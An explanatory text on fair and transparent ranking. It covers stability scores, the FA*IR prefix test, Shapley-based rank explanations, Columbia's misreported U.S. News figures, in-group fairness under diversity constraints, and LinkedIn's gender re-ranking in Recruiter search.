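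The measure is strict partly because it counts a swap between places 99 and 100 as a different ranking. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, give partial credit to orders close to the published one and let the user decide which differences matter. In one of their examples, two orders each cover 20% of the weightings. One is similar to the orders that cover most of the other weightings and scores 0.42, while the other is unlike them and scores 0.21. Chen and Jagadish warn that a stable ranking is not necessarily a good one; a formula that rewarded only size, for example, might be very stable.

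Publishers also change which attributes they count. In September 2026, U.S. News & World Report added a factor for graduates' earnings by major to its university rankings. MIT took first place from Princeton, which had held it for 15 years, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking* (2026). A stability score calculated from the old attributes would not have accounted for the new factor.

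### The fairness test

The Fairness panel runs three statistical tests. One compares a group's share of the top places with its share of the whole list, and another compares pairs of candidates from different groups. The third is the weighted-coin test from *FA*IR*, which covers every prefix. If the first $k$ places contain $x$ members of the protected group and the target share is $p$, the test calculates the probability of getting $x$ or fewer by chance, and rejects the ranking if that probability is no higher than a chosen significance level $\alpha$:

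$$F(x;k,p)=\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{k}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}\le\alpha .$$

Suppose the protected group is women, the target is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If a fair coin decided whether each place went to a woman, the first three places would include no women 12.5% of the time. This is above $\alpha$, so the ranking is allowed. The first four would include no women 6.25% of the time, which is below $\alpha$, so at least one of them must go to a woman. The table shows the minimum number of women for each prefix. It also shows the number of women in the results of two January 2017 searches on XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries.

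| Number of women in the first … places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Search for "economist" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search for "copywriter" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both top tens have one woman, but the copywriter list fails at the fourth place and the economist list at the seventh. The result also depends on the target. Women made up 27% of the first 40 results in both searches, and with a target of 0.3 both top tens would pass. Somebody has to choose the target, and a reader who sees only "fair" or "unfair" would not know how much the result depended on that choice. In the departments example, if half of all departments counted as small, a top ten with no small departments would fail at the fourth place.

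Testing every prefix makes a fair ranking more likely to fail at least one test. When lists are made by tossing a fair coin for each place, 6.25% fail at the fourth place, and some that pass there fail at the seventh or ninth. Over ten places, about 13% of such lists fail at least once, although $\alpha$ was meant to limit false alarms to 10%. Longer lists fail more often.

The remedy is to make each test more lenient. For a list of 40 with a target of 0.5, *FA*IR* lowers the significance level of each test from 0.1 to 0.0313, and for a list of 1,000 to 0.0096. At the level for 40 places, the minimum number of women in the first ten falls from three to two. The standard correction for independent tests would make these tests too lenient. The prefixes overlap, so a list short of women at the fourth place is probably still short at the fifth. *FA*IR* therefore calculates the overall failure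 rate directly and searches for the level that brings it to 10%. For some short lists, no level gives exactly 10%, because the minimums can only change by whole people.

An algorithm can use the same minimums to build a ranking. It sorts protected and other candidates into two lists by score, then fills each place with the best remaining candidate from either list, unless the minimum requires someone from the protected list. This makes it possible to identify anyone the rule places below a less qualified candidate. The label reports only the test result, not who would gain or lose if the publisher acted on it.

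### Explaining one position

The Recipe and Ingredients describe the whole ranking, but a department in 34th place wants to know why it is 34th. Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *ShaRP*, which stands for Shapley Values for Rankings and Preferences, offer an explanation for each position. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In ShaRP, the players are the $n$ attributes and the payoff $v$ is the candidate's rank, its score or its presence in the top-k. Attribute $i$ gets

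$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other attributes. In other words, the value is the average difference that the attribute makes when attributes are added one at a time in every possible order. To see what happens without an attribute, the software substitutes values from other candidates and ranks again.

Scores and ranks can have different explanations. Texas A&M's department came 34th of 189 in a ranking based on publications in four fields. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, but computer systems research contributed most to its rank. Compared with the middle of the list, systems research moved the department up about 21 places, AI 20, interdisciplinary work 19 and theory 2. Pliatsika and colleagues advise the department to concentrate on systems if it wants a higher rank, because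 a higher score improves its rank only if it passes a competitor's score.

They also compare pairs, such as Georgia Tech and Stanford. Georgia Tech ranks one place higher because it is stronger in systems, although it is weaker in the other three fields. In an example with eight college applicants, essays have a weight of 0.2, while grades and test scores have 0.4 each, yet sorting by essay alone gives the same top four in the same order as the weighted score.

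The method also works on learned rankers. Pliatsika and colleagues applied it to models that rank applicants to a moving company by sex, race and weight-lifting ability. One model made little use of sex, but race could change an applicant's position by roughly 400 places in a list of 2,000. Another relied heavily on both sex and race, even after its training data had gone through a fairness correction. A reader would not have had access to a formula or weights for these models. These explanations can be slow to compute. With ten attributes and about 3,500 people, an exact explanation took over half an hour per person, and a close approximation took about nine seconds.

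*RankSHAP* (2024) instead explains whole lists, which is more useful for search results than for explaining a rejection to a job applicant. In *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld (2026) study how much each weight in the ranking formula matters, rather than each attribute of the candidates. They prove that for weighted sums with many attributes, it is computationally infeasible in general to calculate exactly how much a weight affects someone's place in the top-k. Sampling still gives good estimates, and exact calculation is feasible for formulas with a small, fixed number of attributes.

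### Do labels and explanations help people?

The evidence is thin, and most of it is not about full labels. Yang and colleagues demonstrated Ranking Facts without reporting a test on users. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) cites surveys in which people found information faster and more accurately in a label than in other formats, but those labels summarised privacy policies.

Pliatsika and colleagues tested their explanations on 13 researchers and research staff. Seven saw explanations of departments' ranks and answered 73% of the questions correctly, while six saw explanations of departments' scores and answered 67% correctly. The first group was also slightly more confident. With groups this small, a six-point gap is weak evidence that explaining ranks works better. The study also doesn't show how much either kind of explanation helped, because nobody took the test without one.

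*Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) found a larger benefit. Participants had to pick the search result that matched a stated need, and they gave correct answers in 35% less time when the results came with short explanations. The researchers had prepared the results and explanations by hand, so the benefit may not hold for explanations generated by software. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of how a system had combined several people's tastes into one recommendation. Neither text nor text with graphics significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation.

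The difference may depend on whether people need the explanation for what they are doing. In *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (Juneja, Lamba and colleagues, 2024), interviewees without technical backgrounds mostly wanted explanations for complex and critical tasks. They found Google's explanations too obvious, but liked being able to contest results. Choosing a university is a complex and critical task, so a label might work better there than on an everyday search, though none of these studies tested that.

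### Gaming the formula

A label that helps an applicant choose a university also shows the university how to raise its rank. In the example above, B trails A by 0.1 and could pass it by raising its second score from 8.8 to 9.1. The Recipe would show B which score to raise, and the Stability panel would show how close the two universities are. Texas A&M could use ShaRP's advice in the same way.

Whether this is harmful depends on how well the attributes measure what readers care about. Students benefit if the department hires good systems researchers, but not if its existing staff just split their work into more papers to raise the count. Asudeh and colleagues note that ranking formulas are known to affect university policy, so the publisher's choice of weights can change the institutions being ranked.

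Hiding the formula offers limited protection. In *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings*, Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta (2022) describe the published methods of university rankings as long but lacking detail, since they give the weight of a broad factor such as faculty resources without a full formula. Universities can still make educated guesses about which figures matter. Students, who have no staff to do this, cannot check the ranking or recalculate it with more weight on teaching. Partial secrecy may therefore hurt readers more than it hinders universities, and full secrecy is illegal where platforms must disclose their main criteria.

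### Columbia's figures

An institution can also report false figures. Columbia University rose from 18th place in the U.S. News ranking in 1988 to joint second in September 2021, according to the student news site Bwog. To find out why, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, compared the figures the university had given U.S. News with other sources. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, Thaddeus (2022) called several key figures inaccurate, dubious or highly misleading.

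According to the summary of the *Investigation*, Columbia claimed that 96.5% of its non-medical faculty were full-time, while its reports to the US Department of Education implied about 74.1%. It claimed six students per faculty member, but the number had to be between eight and eleven by U.S. News's method. The ranking also rewarded universities for claiming to spend more on instruction, and U.S. News did not publish the amounts, so readers could not check them.

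In March 2022, U.S. News asked Columbia to substantiate its data, and it later removed the university from the ranking. Columbia said it needed more time for a review and would not submit data for the next edition. In September it admitted that some figures had been wrong. U.S. News then ranked Columbia 18th, using federal data and its own survey of universities. Where it had no outside source, The Daily Beast reports, it "assigned" values, which Thaddeus took to be more or less made up. Columbia had fallen sixteen places in a year without becoming a much worse university, and nobody outside U.S. News could tell how much of the fall came from the corrected figures and how much from the assigned values.

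A label on the 2021 ranking would not have exposed Columbia's incorrect data. Ranking Facts would have reported the formula correctly, identified the attributes most associated with a high rank, and calculated stability and diversity from the numbers Columbia supplied. Its stability measures allow for small errors or different weights, but not for a figure that is wrong by 22 percentage points in the university's favour. The label might even have made the ranking look more trustworthy.

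The numbers that contradicted Columbia's were public. *The 100 percent figure was rounded up* (2022), a post on a Columbia statistics blog, expresses amazement that it took so long for anyone to notice. Disclosure lets people check figures, but someone still has to do it, and Thaddeus had the skill and the curiosity. A more useful label would show who supplied each figure, whether anyone had checked it, and how it compares with official data, so Columbia's 96.5% would have appeared next to the official 74.1%.

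Some figures have no official counterpart, and disputes over the rest can take years. Farrington (2026), in *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings*, reports that more than 2,000 online students of the University of Southern California's education school say inflated U.S. News rankings drove up what they paid. The trial was due to start on 8 December 2026.

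## Choosing a committee: how diversity requirements can be unfair within groups

A selector who wants a more diverse result can impose diversity constraints, which set a minimum, and sometimes a maximum, number of people to choose from each group. In *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) explain that when these constraints cover several attributes at once, the people chosen from a group may not be its highest-scoring members, and that this affects low-scoring groups more.

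### Twelve candidates for four places

In their example, 12 people apply for four places on a committee. The numbers are their scores.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The committee must have two men and two women, with at least one member of each race. Without the race requirement, the selector would take A, B, C and D, whose scores total 388. The highest-scoring committee that meets all the requirements is A, B, G and K, with a total of 373. It includes the two best men, who are also the two best White candidates, but passes over the two best women (C and D), the two best Black candidates (E and F) and the two best Asian candidates (I and J). A committee of A, C, E and K totals 372 and includes the best man, the best woman, the best White candidate and a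 Black candidate with that group's highest score.

Neither requirement alone would have caused this. The top four already include two men and two women, so requiring only gender balance would change nothing. With only the race requirement, the selector would take A, B, E and I, all men and the highest scorers of their races. The problem arises when one person can satisfy two requirements. G counts as a woman and as a Black member, and K as a woman and as an Asian member, so these two fill both women's places and both remaining racial minimums. That leaves two places for the highest scorers, A and B. If C took one of the women's places, a man would have to meet the Black or the Asian minimum, and B would drop out. The test in *FA\*IR* avoids the problem because it covers a single attribute.

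### Two measures of in-group fairness

A selection has in-group fairness if the people chosen from each group are its highest scorers. Yang and colleagues measure how far a selection falls short in two ways. The simpler measure divides the lowest accepted score in group $v$, called $a_v$, by the highest rejected score, $b_v$:

$$\text{IGF-Ratio}(v)=\frac{a_v}{b_v}.$$

It counts as 1 if nobody in the group lost out to a lower scorer. The other measure looks at each chosen member $i$ in turn, takes everyone in the group who scored at least as high, and works out what share of their combined score belongs to people who were also chosen. The group's value is the lowest of these shares:

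$$\text{IGF-Aggregated}(v)=\min_{i}\frac{C_v(i)}{T_v(i)}.$$

Here $T_v(i)$ is the combined score of everyone in the group who scored at least as high as $i$, and $C_v(i)$ is the chosen people's part of that total. For women on the first committee, G's share is the lowest, at 90/(96 + 95 + 90), or 0.32. The table gives both measures for both committees, with E placed ahead of F and I ahead of J to break ties.

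| Group | Ratio, with A, B, G, K | Ratio, with A, C, E, K | Aggregated, with A, B, G, K | Aggregated, with A, C, E, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 86/96 = 0.896 | 86/95 = 0.905 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Men | 1 | 91/98 = 0.929 | 1 | 0.66 |
| White | 1 | 96/98 = 0.980 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Black | 90/91 = 0.989 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Asian | 86/87 = 0.989 | 86/87 = 0.989 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The ratio takes only two people from each group into account, so it ignores the six points by which C outscores G. K is the lowest-scoring woman on both committees, and the best rejected woman changes only from C to D, who scored one point less. The women's ratio therefore rises by less than 0.01 while the men's falls by 0.07, which makes the second committee look like a poor trade-off.

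The scale of the scores also makes the gain look smaller. All 12 scores lie between 83 and 99, so no ratio could fall below 0.84. Subtracting 80 from every score would leave the order of the candidates unchanged, but the men's ratio on the second committee would drop from 0.93 to 0.61. The ratio is therefore easier to interpret for scores with a natural zero, such as a count of publications, than for exam marks. The aggregated measure rewards choosing C and E more, and it also shows more clearly that men and White candidates are disadvantaged.

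### Finding a balanced committee

Yang and colleagues find the best selection with an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let $x_i$ be 1 if person $i$ is chosen and 0 if not. For a committee of $k$ people, the program is to

$$\text{maximise }\sum_i s_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i=k,\qquad \sum_{i\in I_v}x_i\ge \ell_v\ \text{ for every group } v,$$

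where $I_v$ is the group and $\ell_v$ its minimum. In the example, $\ell_v$ is 2 for each sex and 1 for each race. For a ranked list, the program has a variable for each person in each position, and it can apply a minimum to every prefix.

To keep a group's ratio at or above some level $q_v$, the program adds three conditions, the first two of them for every member $i$:

$$a_v\le\bigl(\lambda-(\lambda-1)x_i\bigr)s_i,\qquad b_v\ge(1-x_i)\,s_i,\qquad a_v\ge q_v b_v .$$

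The constant $\lambda$ is the highest score in the data divided by the lowest. If $i$ is chosen, the first condition becomes $a_v\le s_i$, so $a_v$ cannot exceed the lowest chosen score. If $i$ is rejected, the limit on $a_v$ becomes $\lambda s_i$, which is at least the highest score in the data, so the condition has no effect. The second condition makes $b_v$ at least as high as every rejected score, and the third enforces the ratio.

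The requirements may make it impossible for every group to reach 1, so Yang and colleagues set the levels $q_v$ using leximin, a rule from the economics of fair division. It raises the value of the worst-off group as far as possible, then that of the next worst-off, and so on. The software first tests whether every group can have a value of at least 0.5. If so, it tries 0.75, and if not, 0.25, and it keeps narrowing the range until it finds the limit. It then fixes the value of the group that cannot go higher and repeats the search for the others.

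In the example, no committee can give every group a ratio above 86/95. If the Asian member is a woman, the women's ratio is at most 86/95. If the Asian member is a man, the men's ratio is at most 87/98, which is lower. Leximin therefore selects A, C, E and K. With the aggregated measure, it selects A, C, G and I, who also total 372. The lowest value is 0.3309 for that committee and 0.3308 for A, C, E and K, so two of the four places depend on a difference smaller than the precision of any plausible set of marks.

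A fixed choice also means F never gets a place, despite having the same score as E. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) instead draws a ranking at random from those that meet the group requirements, with probabilities chosen to benefit the worst-off individuals as much as possible.

### What balance costs

Yang and colleagues tried their method on two real datasets. One contained 5,110 people from a US survey of medical spending. They were scored by how many trips they made for medical care and grouped by race (eight groups) and age (two groups). The other contained 51 American computer science departments, scored by publications and grouped by size and region. Each group's share of every prefix had to roughly match its share of the data.

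In the medical data, some groups had values below 0.1 on both measures before balancing, and American Indians and young people had the lowest values. Both groups tended to have low scores. Choosing a young American Indian, even one far from the top of either group, could meet two minimums with one place and leave another place free for a high scorer. Small departments and southern departments did badly for the same reason.

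The table shows the percentage of utility lost, compared with a list that has no requirements.

| Dataset | Length of list | Lost to diversity | Further loss, balancing the ratio | Further loss, balancing the aggregated measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 20 | 28 | 5 | 3 |
| | 40 | 34 | 7 | 3 |
| | 60 | 34 | 5 | 1 |
| | 80 | 33 | 3 | 3 |
| | 100 | 28 | 4 | 5 |
| Departments | 8 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
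| | 10 | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| | 12 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| | 16 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

Balancing reduced utility much less than diversity did. In the medical list of 40, diversity left 66% of the utility, and balancing the ratio removed another 7 percentage points, about 11% of what remained. Balancing reduced unfairness but also shifted some of it between groups. With the aggregated measure, the lowest value in the medical data rose at every list length and American Indians gained a lot, but White people ended up significantly worse off.

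The diversity requirement reduced the committee's total score by only 4%, because the candidates' scores were close together. The pattern also occurs in real medical data, but this is weak evidence of harm, because seeing a doctor more often doesn't make someone more deserving of a place in a study.

### How hard the problem is

Even checking whether a set of diversity requirements can be met can be hard. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, proved that this problem is NP-hard if a candidate can belong to three or more groups. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to decide whether a certain number of teams can be picked from a list of three-person teams so that nobody is on two of them. Each team becomes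 a candidate and each person becomes a group, with at most one candidate chosen from each group. A fast way to check diversity requirements would therefore solve the team puzzle quickly too.

Yang and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using integer programs, which can also be slow in the worst case. But each of their candidates belongs to only two groups, such as a race and a sex. *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2017) shows that a fast check exists in that case for an unordered committee. A fast check also exists when the number of groups is small and fixed, because only the number of people from each combination of groups matters. The 12 candidates fall into six combinations of race and sex, so there are at most 126 ways to divide four places among them.

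The computational hardness seems to matter little for selections of moderate size. Yang and colleagues' slowest program took a few minutes. In the experiments in *DiRe Committee* (2021), when the minimums for each attribute added up to less than the committee's size, a valid committee existed in all but one case. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi designed their method for items such as web pages, and warned that using it on people would give equally good candidates different chances of a high place depending on their groups.

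### When candidates arrive one at a time

An employer may have to accept or reject each candidate straight after the interview. Stoyanovich, Yang and Jagadish (2018), in *Online Set Selection with Fairness and Diversity Constraints*, build on the classic secretary problem, in which candidates arrive in random order and the employer wants to hire the best one. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% of candidates, then hire the first one who is better than all of them. This finds the best candidate about 37% of the time.

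Suppose the employer wants several people, including a minimum number of women, and women's scores run lower than men's. If the employer bases a single standard on everyone in the warm-up period, men's scores will mostly determine it and few women will reach it. The employer then has to fill the minimum with whichever women come last, so unfairness within a group can arise with only one sensitive attribute. Stoyanovich and colleagues propose a separate warm-up period and standard for each group. They tested this on 10,000 simulated candidates in two equal groups, where everyone in one group scored below everyone in the other. Separate standards led to better choices from both groups than a common standard did, especially from the low-scoring group, and the quality of the choices was similar in the two groups.

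Whether candidates keep their order within each group also depends on what the employer tries to equalise. In the hiring model of *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), the best way to select equal numbers from two groups is to raise the priority of everyone in the under-represented group by one amount and lower everyone else's by the same amount. This preserves the order within each group. If the employer wants to inspect equal numbers of candidates from each group, the best policy may change that order.

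Stoyanovich and colleagues give each person a single label, so a Black woman counts towards a combined category for Black women. *Diversity-Fair Online Selection* (2025) allows each arriving candidate to count towards several goals. The employer may know how many women and how many Black candidates will come, but not how many will be Black women.

### Intersecting groups

The committee of A, B, G and K meets its requirements for sex and for race, but both men are White and neither woman is. Checking one attribute at a time cannot reveal this.

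Separate minimums can also fail people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model a selector who undervalues women by one factor, Black candidates by another, and Black women by the product of both. If each factor is 0.8, the selector values a Black woman with a true value of 100 at 64, and a White woman with a true value of 81 at about 65. A selector who needs one more woman will therefore pick the White woman. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no set of separate minimums fully corrects this bias, and that in some cases even the best set achieves only 8/9 of the utility an unbiased selector would get.

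Selecting a minimum number of candidates from each combination of groups, nearly in proportion to its share of the pool, recovers almost all of the utility, even if the selector does not know how strong the bias is. The proof assumes that true ability has the same distribution in every combination, which is close to the belief that "we are all equal". Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to expect the utility to be recovered.

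Such minimums quickly become impractical. A committee of four cannot include all six combinations of race and sex. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, leaving few people in each. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), on choosing citizens' panels, adds that the share of the population with a complex combination of attributes may be unknown. It instead measures how many different combinations a panel contains and how strongly its members' attributes are correlated. By these measures, A, C, E and K are an improvement, because the two White members are a man and a woman, and the other two members are also a man and a woman.

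### Are scores comparable across groups?

In-group fairness compares women with women and Black candidates with Black candidates, but any complaint it raises about the highest-scoring committee that meets the diversity requirements still involves a comparison across race or sex. That committee never passes over anyone for a lower scorer of the same race and sex, because swapping the two would raise the total score without changing the number of members from each group. Choosing K ahead of C therefore wrongs C only if a score means the same for an Asian woman as for a White woman.

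In *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017) consider populations whose skills cannot be compared directly, such as footballers, mathematicians and singers. They define quality as a person's rank within their own population. If each race counts as a population, C, G and K are equal in quality because each ranks third out of four. Stoyanovich and colleagues' separate standards follow similar reasoning. Those who believe that "what you see is what you get" would answer that C has a real grievance because C scored ten points more than K.

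People who trust the scores can prefer A, C, E and K to the committee with the highest total because it includes the top scorer from more groups. People who trust only comparisons within a race and sex can prefer it because nobody on it is outscored by someone of the same race and sex, whereas the committee with the highest total includes B, the second-best White man, and leaves out C, the best White woman. The two sides would disagree more if balancing lowered the total by more than one point.

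Scores can also be more reliable for one group than for another. Emelianov (2021) compares a selector who ignores this difference with one who corrects for it. The first selects too few people from the group with reliable scores, because noise pushes more of the other group to the top. Correcting for the noise reverses the disparity, so too few people are selected from the group with unreliable scores.

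Another approach is to correct the scores before choosing anyone. Zehlike and colleagues describe CIF-Rank, a method that estimates what each person's score would be if everyone belonged to the same combination of race and sex. The user has to say which differences are legitimate. A moving company might accept men's higher scores on a weight-lifting test as legitimate but attribute racial differences on the same test to discrimination. The result depends on a causal model that critics can dispute, but the company has to state its assumptions.

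In the United States, using different standards for different groups also carries legal risk. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-$k$ Selection* (2025) cites Ricci v. DeStefano, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. The paper proposes adjusting the formula's weights for everyone, as in the example of the manager who scored experience and college grades. Nobody then loses a place to someone who scores lower under the new formula, although they may still lose one to someone who scored lower under the old one. Adjusting the weights is also harder when there are requirements on several attributes. In an admissions example in *Generalizing Fair Top-$k$ Selection* (2026), changing the weights by at most 0.05 may be enough to meet a requirement on gender but not one on race.

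## LinkedIn's recruiter search: fairness that needs private data

The selection methods described so far all assume that the selector knows each candidate's sex and race. LinkedIn knows the race of only a small minority of its members, but it has worked on the fairness of its rankings since 2018. It first re-ranked recruiters' search results using a guess at each candidate's gender, and later began to measure racial bias with encrypted estimates.

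In LinkedIn Recruiter, a recruiter enters criteria such as a job title, skills and a place, and the software scores the members who match and lists them 25 to a page. Part of the score used to depend on how likely someone was to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021) reports that LinkedIn discovered its matching software was referring more men than women for open roles because men often look for new jobs more aggressively. LinkedIn built more software to counteract this, and in October 2018 it announced that search results would be representative. *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (2018), in the trade magazine Recruiter, gives the example of a search that matches 6,500 engineers, 40% of them women, in which women will make up 40% of every page.

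### Skew and its discounted variant

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn did this. In each search, the target for each gender is its share of the candidates who match the recruiter's criteria. Using its share of all members instead would set the same target proportion of women for every search, whatever the job.

With this choice, LinkedIn treats everyone who matches a search as qualified and does not correct any imbalance in who matches. A LinkedIn vice-president told Fortune (2022) that women tend to list soft skills on their profiles while men lean towards technical ones. A search for technical skills could therefore miss qualified women before the ranking begins, and the target for women would be too low.

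The main measure of success is skew, which compares a group's share of the top-k with its target share:

$$\text{Skew}_{a}@k=\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the first } k \text{ places}}{\text{target share of group } a}\right).$$

A skew of zero means the group has its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. The logarithm puts half the target share and double the target share equally far from zero. In an example from Geyik and colleagues, 32,000 men and 48,000 women match a search, so men's target is 40%, but men fill 20 of the first 100 places. Men's skew is ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69. (The paper gives −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm of the same ratio.) Women's skew is ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. MinSkew is the skew of the most under-represented group, here −0.69.

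Skew describes only one cut-off at a time. A second measure, normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL), covers the whole list:

$$\text{NDKL}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\,d_i,\qquad Z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the average of the groups' skews in the first $i$ places, weighted by each group's share of those places. For the first 100 places in the example, it is 0.2 × (−0.69) + 0.8 × 0.29, or about 0.09. The discount is the same one used for utility, so an imbalance near the top counts more.

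NDKL does not show which group is underrepresented. If the target is half men and half women, a shortage of women scores the same as an equal shortage of men. A short list also cannot reach the perfect score of zero, because the first place alone cannot reflect a mix of genders. With equal targets and four places, even the best possible order scores 0.28.

### DetGreedy, step by step

LinkedIn deployed a re-ranking algorithm called DetGreedy. If a group's target share is $p$, the algorithm is designed to keep the number of group members in the first $k$ places between $pk$ rounded down and $pk$ rounded up. It fills one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, that group's best remaining candidate gets the place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

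Suppose ten people match a search. The six men score 95, 93, 90, 88, 85 and 80, and the four women score 86, 84, 78 and 70. The targets are 60% men and 40% women.

| Place | Men allowed so far | Women allowed so far | Chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Man, 95 | Highest score |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | Man, 93 | Highest score |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Woman, 86 | Women would fall below their minimum |
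| 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | Man, 90 | Highest score |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Woman, 84 | Women would fall below their minimum |

Sorting by score would put four men and one woman in the first five places. DetGreedy moves the man with 88 points from fourth place to sixth and lowers the total score of the top five from 452 to 448, a loss of under 1%. Candidates of the same gender stay in score order, so the re-ranking is fair within each group.

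The women in this example get their places as late as the rule allows. The average exposure is 0.69 for the three men and 0.44 for the two women, although the top five match the target exactly. The rule guarantees even less to a smaller group. If women make up 10% of the matching candidates, the first nine places need not include any women.

Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets the minimums for up to three groups, provided each has enough candidates. With four or more, it can fail. Suppose two groups have targets of 40% each and two others 10% each, and the highest scorers come from the two small groups. DetGreedy gives them the first two places. By the third place, both large groups should have a member, but there is room for only one. Their DetConstSort algorithm avoids this by planning further ahead, and they prove that it works for any number of groups. LinkedIn chose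 DetGreedy because it was simple to implement, lost the least utility in simulations, and works for two gender groups.

The re-ranking runs after each of two rounds of scoring, so women who would have been cut after the first round can still reach the second. Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking partly because it can run after other rules that change the list, such as one that removes people who already work for the recruiter's company.

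### The live test

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn tested re-ranking on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the rest saw results sorted by score. A search counted as representative if neither gender fell below its minimum in any prefix. By this measure, 33% of searches sorted by score were representative, compared with 95% of re-ranked ones. Average MinSkew over the first 100 places improved from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worse-off gender typically had about 77% of its target share without re-ranking and 99% with it.

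The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies they got both stayed within 1% of their previous levels, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

The test is good evidence that recruiters lost little, but much weaker evidence that women gained, because the published results do not include how many women the recruiters contacted or hired. More visibility can also be unwelcome. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), which covers a feature that suggests profiles, warns that recommending someone too often can bring them spam and unwanted requests to connect.

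### Whose gender?

The software needs a gender for every candidate in order to fill places by gender. Geyik and colleagues mention in an appendix that the system counts matching candidates by "inferred gender", but they do not explain how LinkedIn infers it. The figures of 95% and −0.011 depend on these guesses. If the software misclassifies a man as a woman, he fills a place meant for a woman, and the evaluation also counts him as a woman.

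A LinkedIn representative said that the company does not tag individuals as male or female, to avoid misgendering them, according to HR Brew's *Everything you need to know about LinkedIn's new DEI recruiting tool* (2022). This may refer only to what recruiters see, since the new tool showed them the ratio of men to women in a search but not individual labels. An employment lawyer told HR Brew that he would not want predictions about gender to play any role in considering a candidate. They do play a role in DetGreedy, because a guess about a candidate's gender can move that candidate up or down the list.

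### When the guesses are wrong

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested what happens when a fair ranking algorithm uses such guesses. They chose LinkedIn's DetConstSort because they wanted to cover combinations of race and gender, which create too many groups for DetGreedy.

They began with simulated candidates in six populations of three or four racial groups. For each population, they drew random scores for 1,000 people per group, produced a re-ranked list of 300, and repeated this 100 times at each level of accuracy, from 10% to 100%. Fairness got worse as accuracy fell. In some populations, when accuracy was low, the re-ranked lists were less fair than the original lists.

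They then used three real rankings: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 American startup founders by money raised, and 1,115 equestrians by rating. The people in them had stated their own gender. For race, three crowd workers labelled each person's photograph, and Ghosh and colleagues used the majority label. They compared re-ranking based on these labels with re-ranking based on labels that software inferred from names or faces.

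The algorithm made all three rankings fairer when it used the better labels. When it used guesses from one of the name-based tools, it made the chess ranking less fair than the original. That tool labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. Places meant for Hispanic men went largely to others, and the actual Hispanic men were even more under-represented than before. In the ranking of founders, another tool failed to recognise three high-scoring Black men as Black. To compensate, the algorithm moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions, and Black men ended up over-represented.

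The errors hardly affected utility, so an operator that monitored only the quality of its results would not notice them. LinkedIn's checks on messages sent and accepted could have missed the same problem.

Even a low error rate can matter if scores differ between groups. Suppose 600 men and 400 women match a search, and the software mislabels 5% of each group, so it treats 30 men as women. In the extreme case where every man outscores every woman, those 30 men rank first among the people labelled as women, and the first 70 results contain no women. The list would still look perfectly representative by the software's labels. Real scores overlap far more, so the actual effect would be much smaller, but mislabelled people with high scores always matter most.

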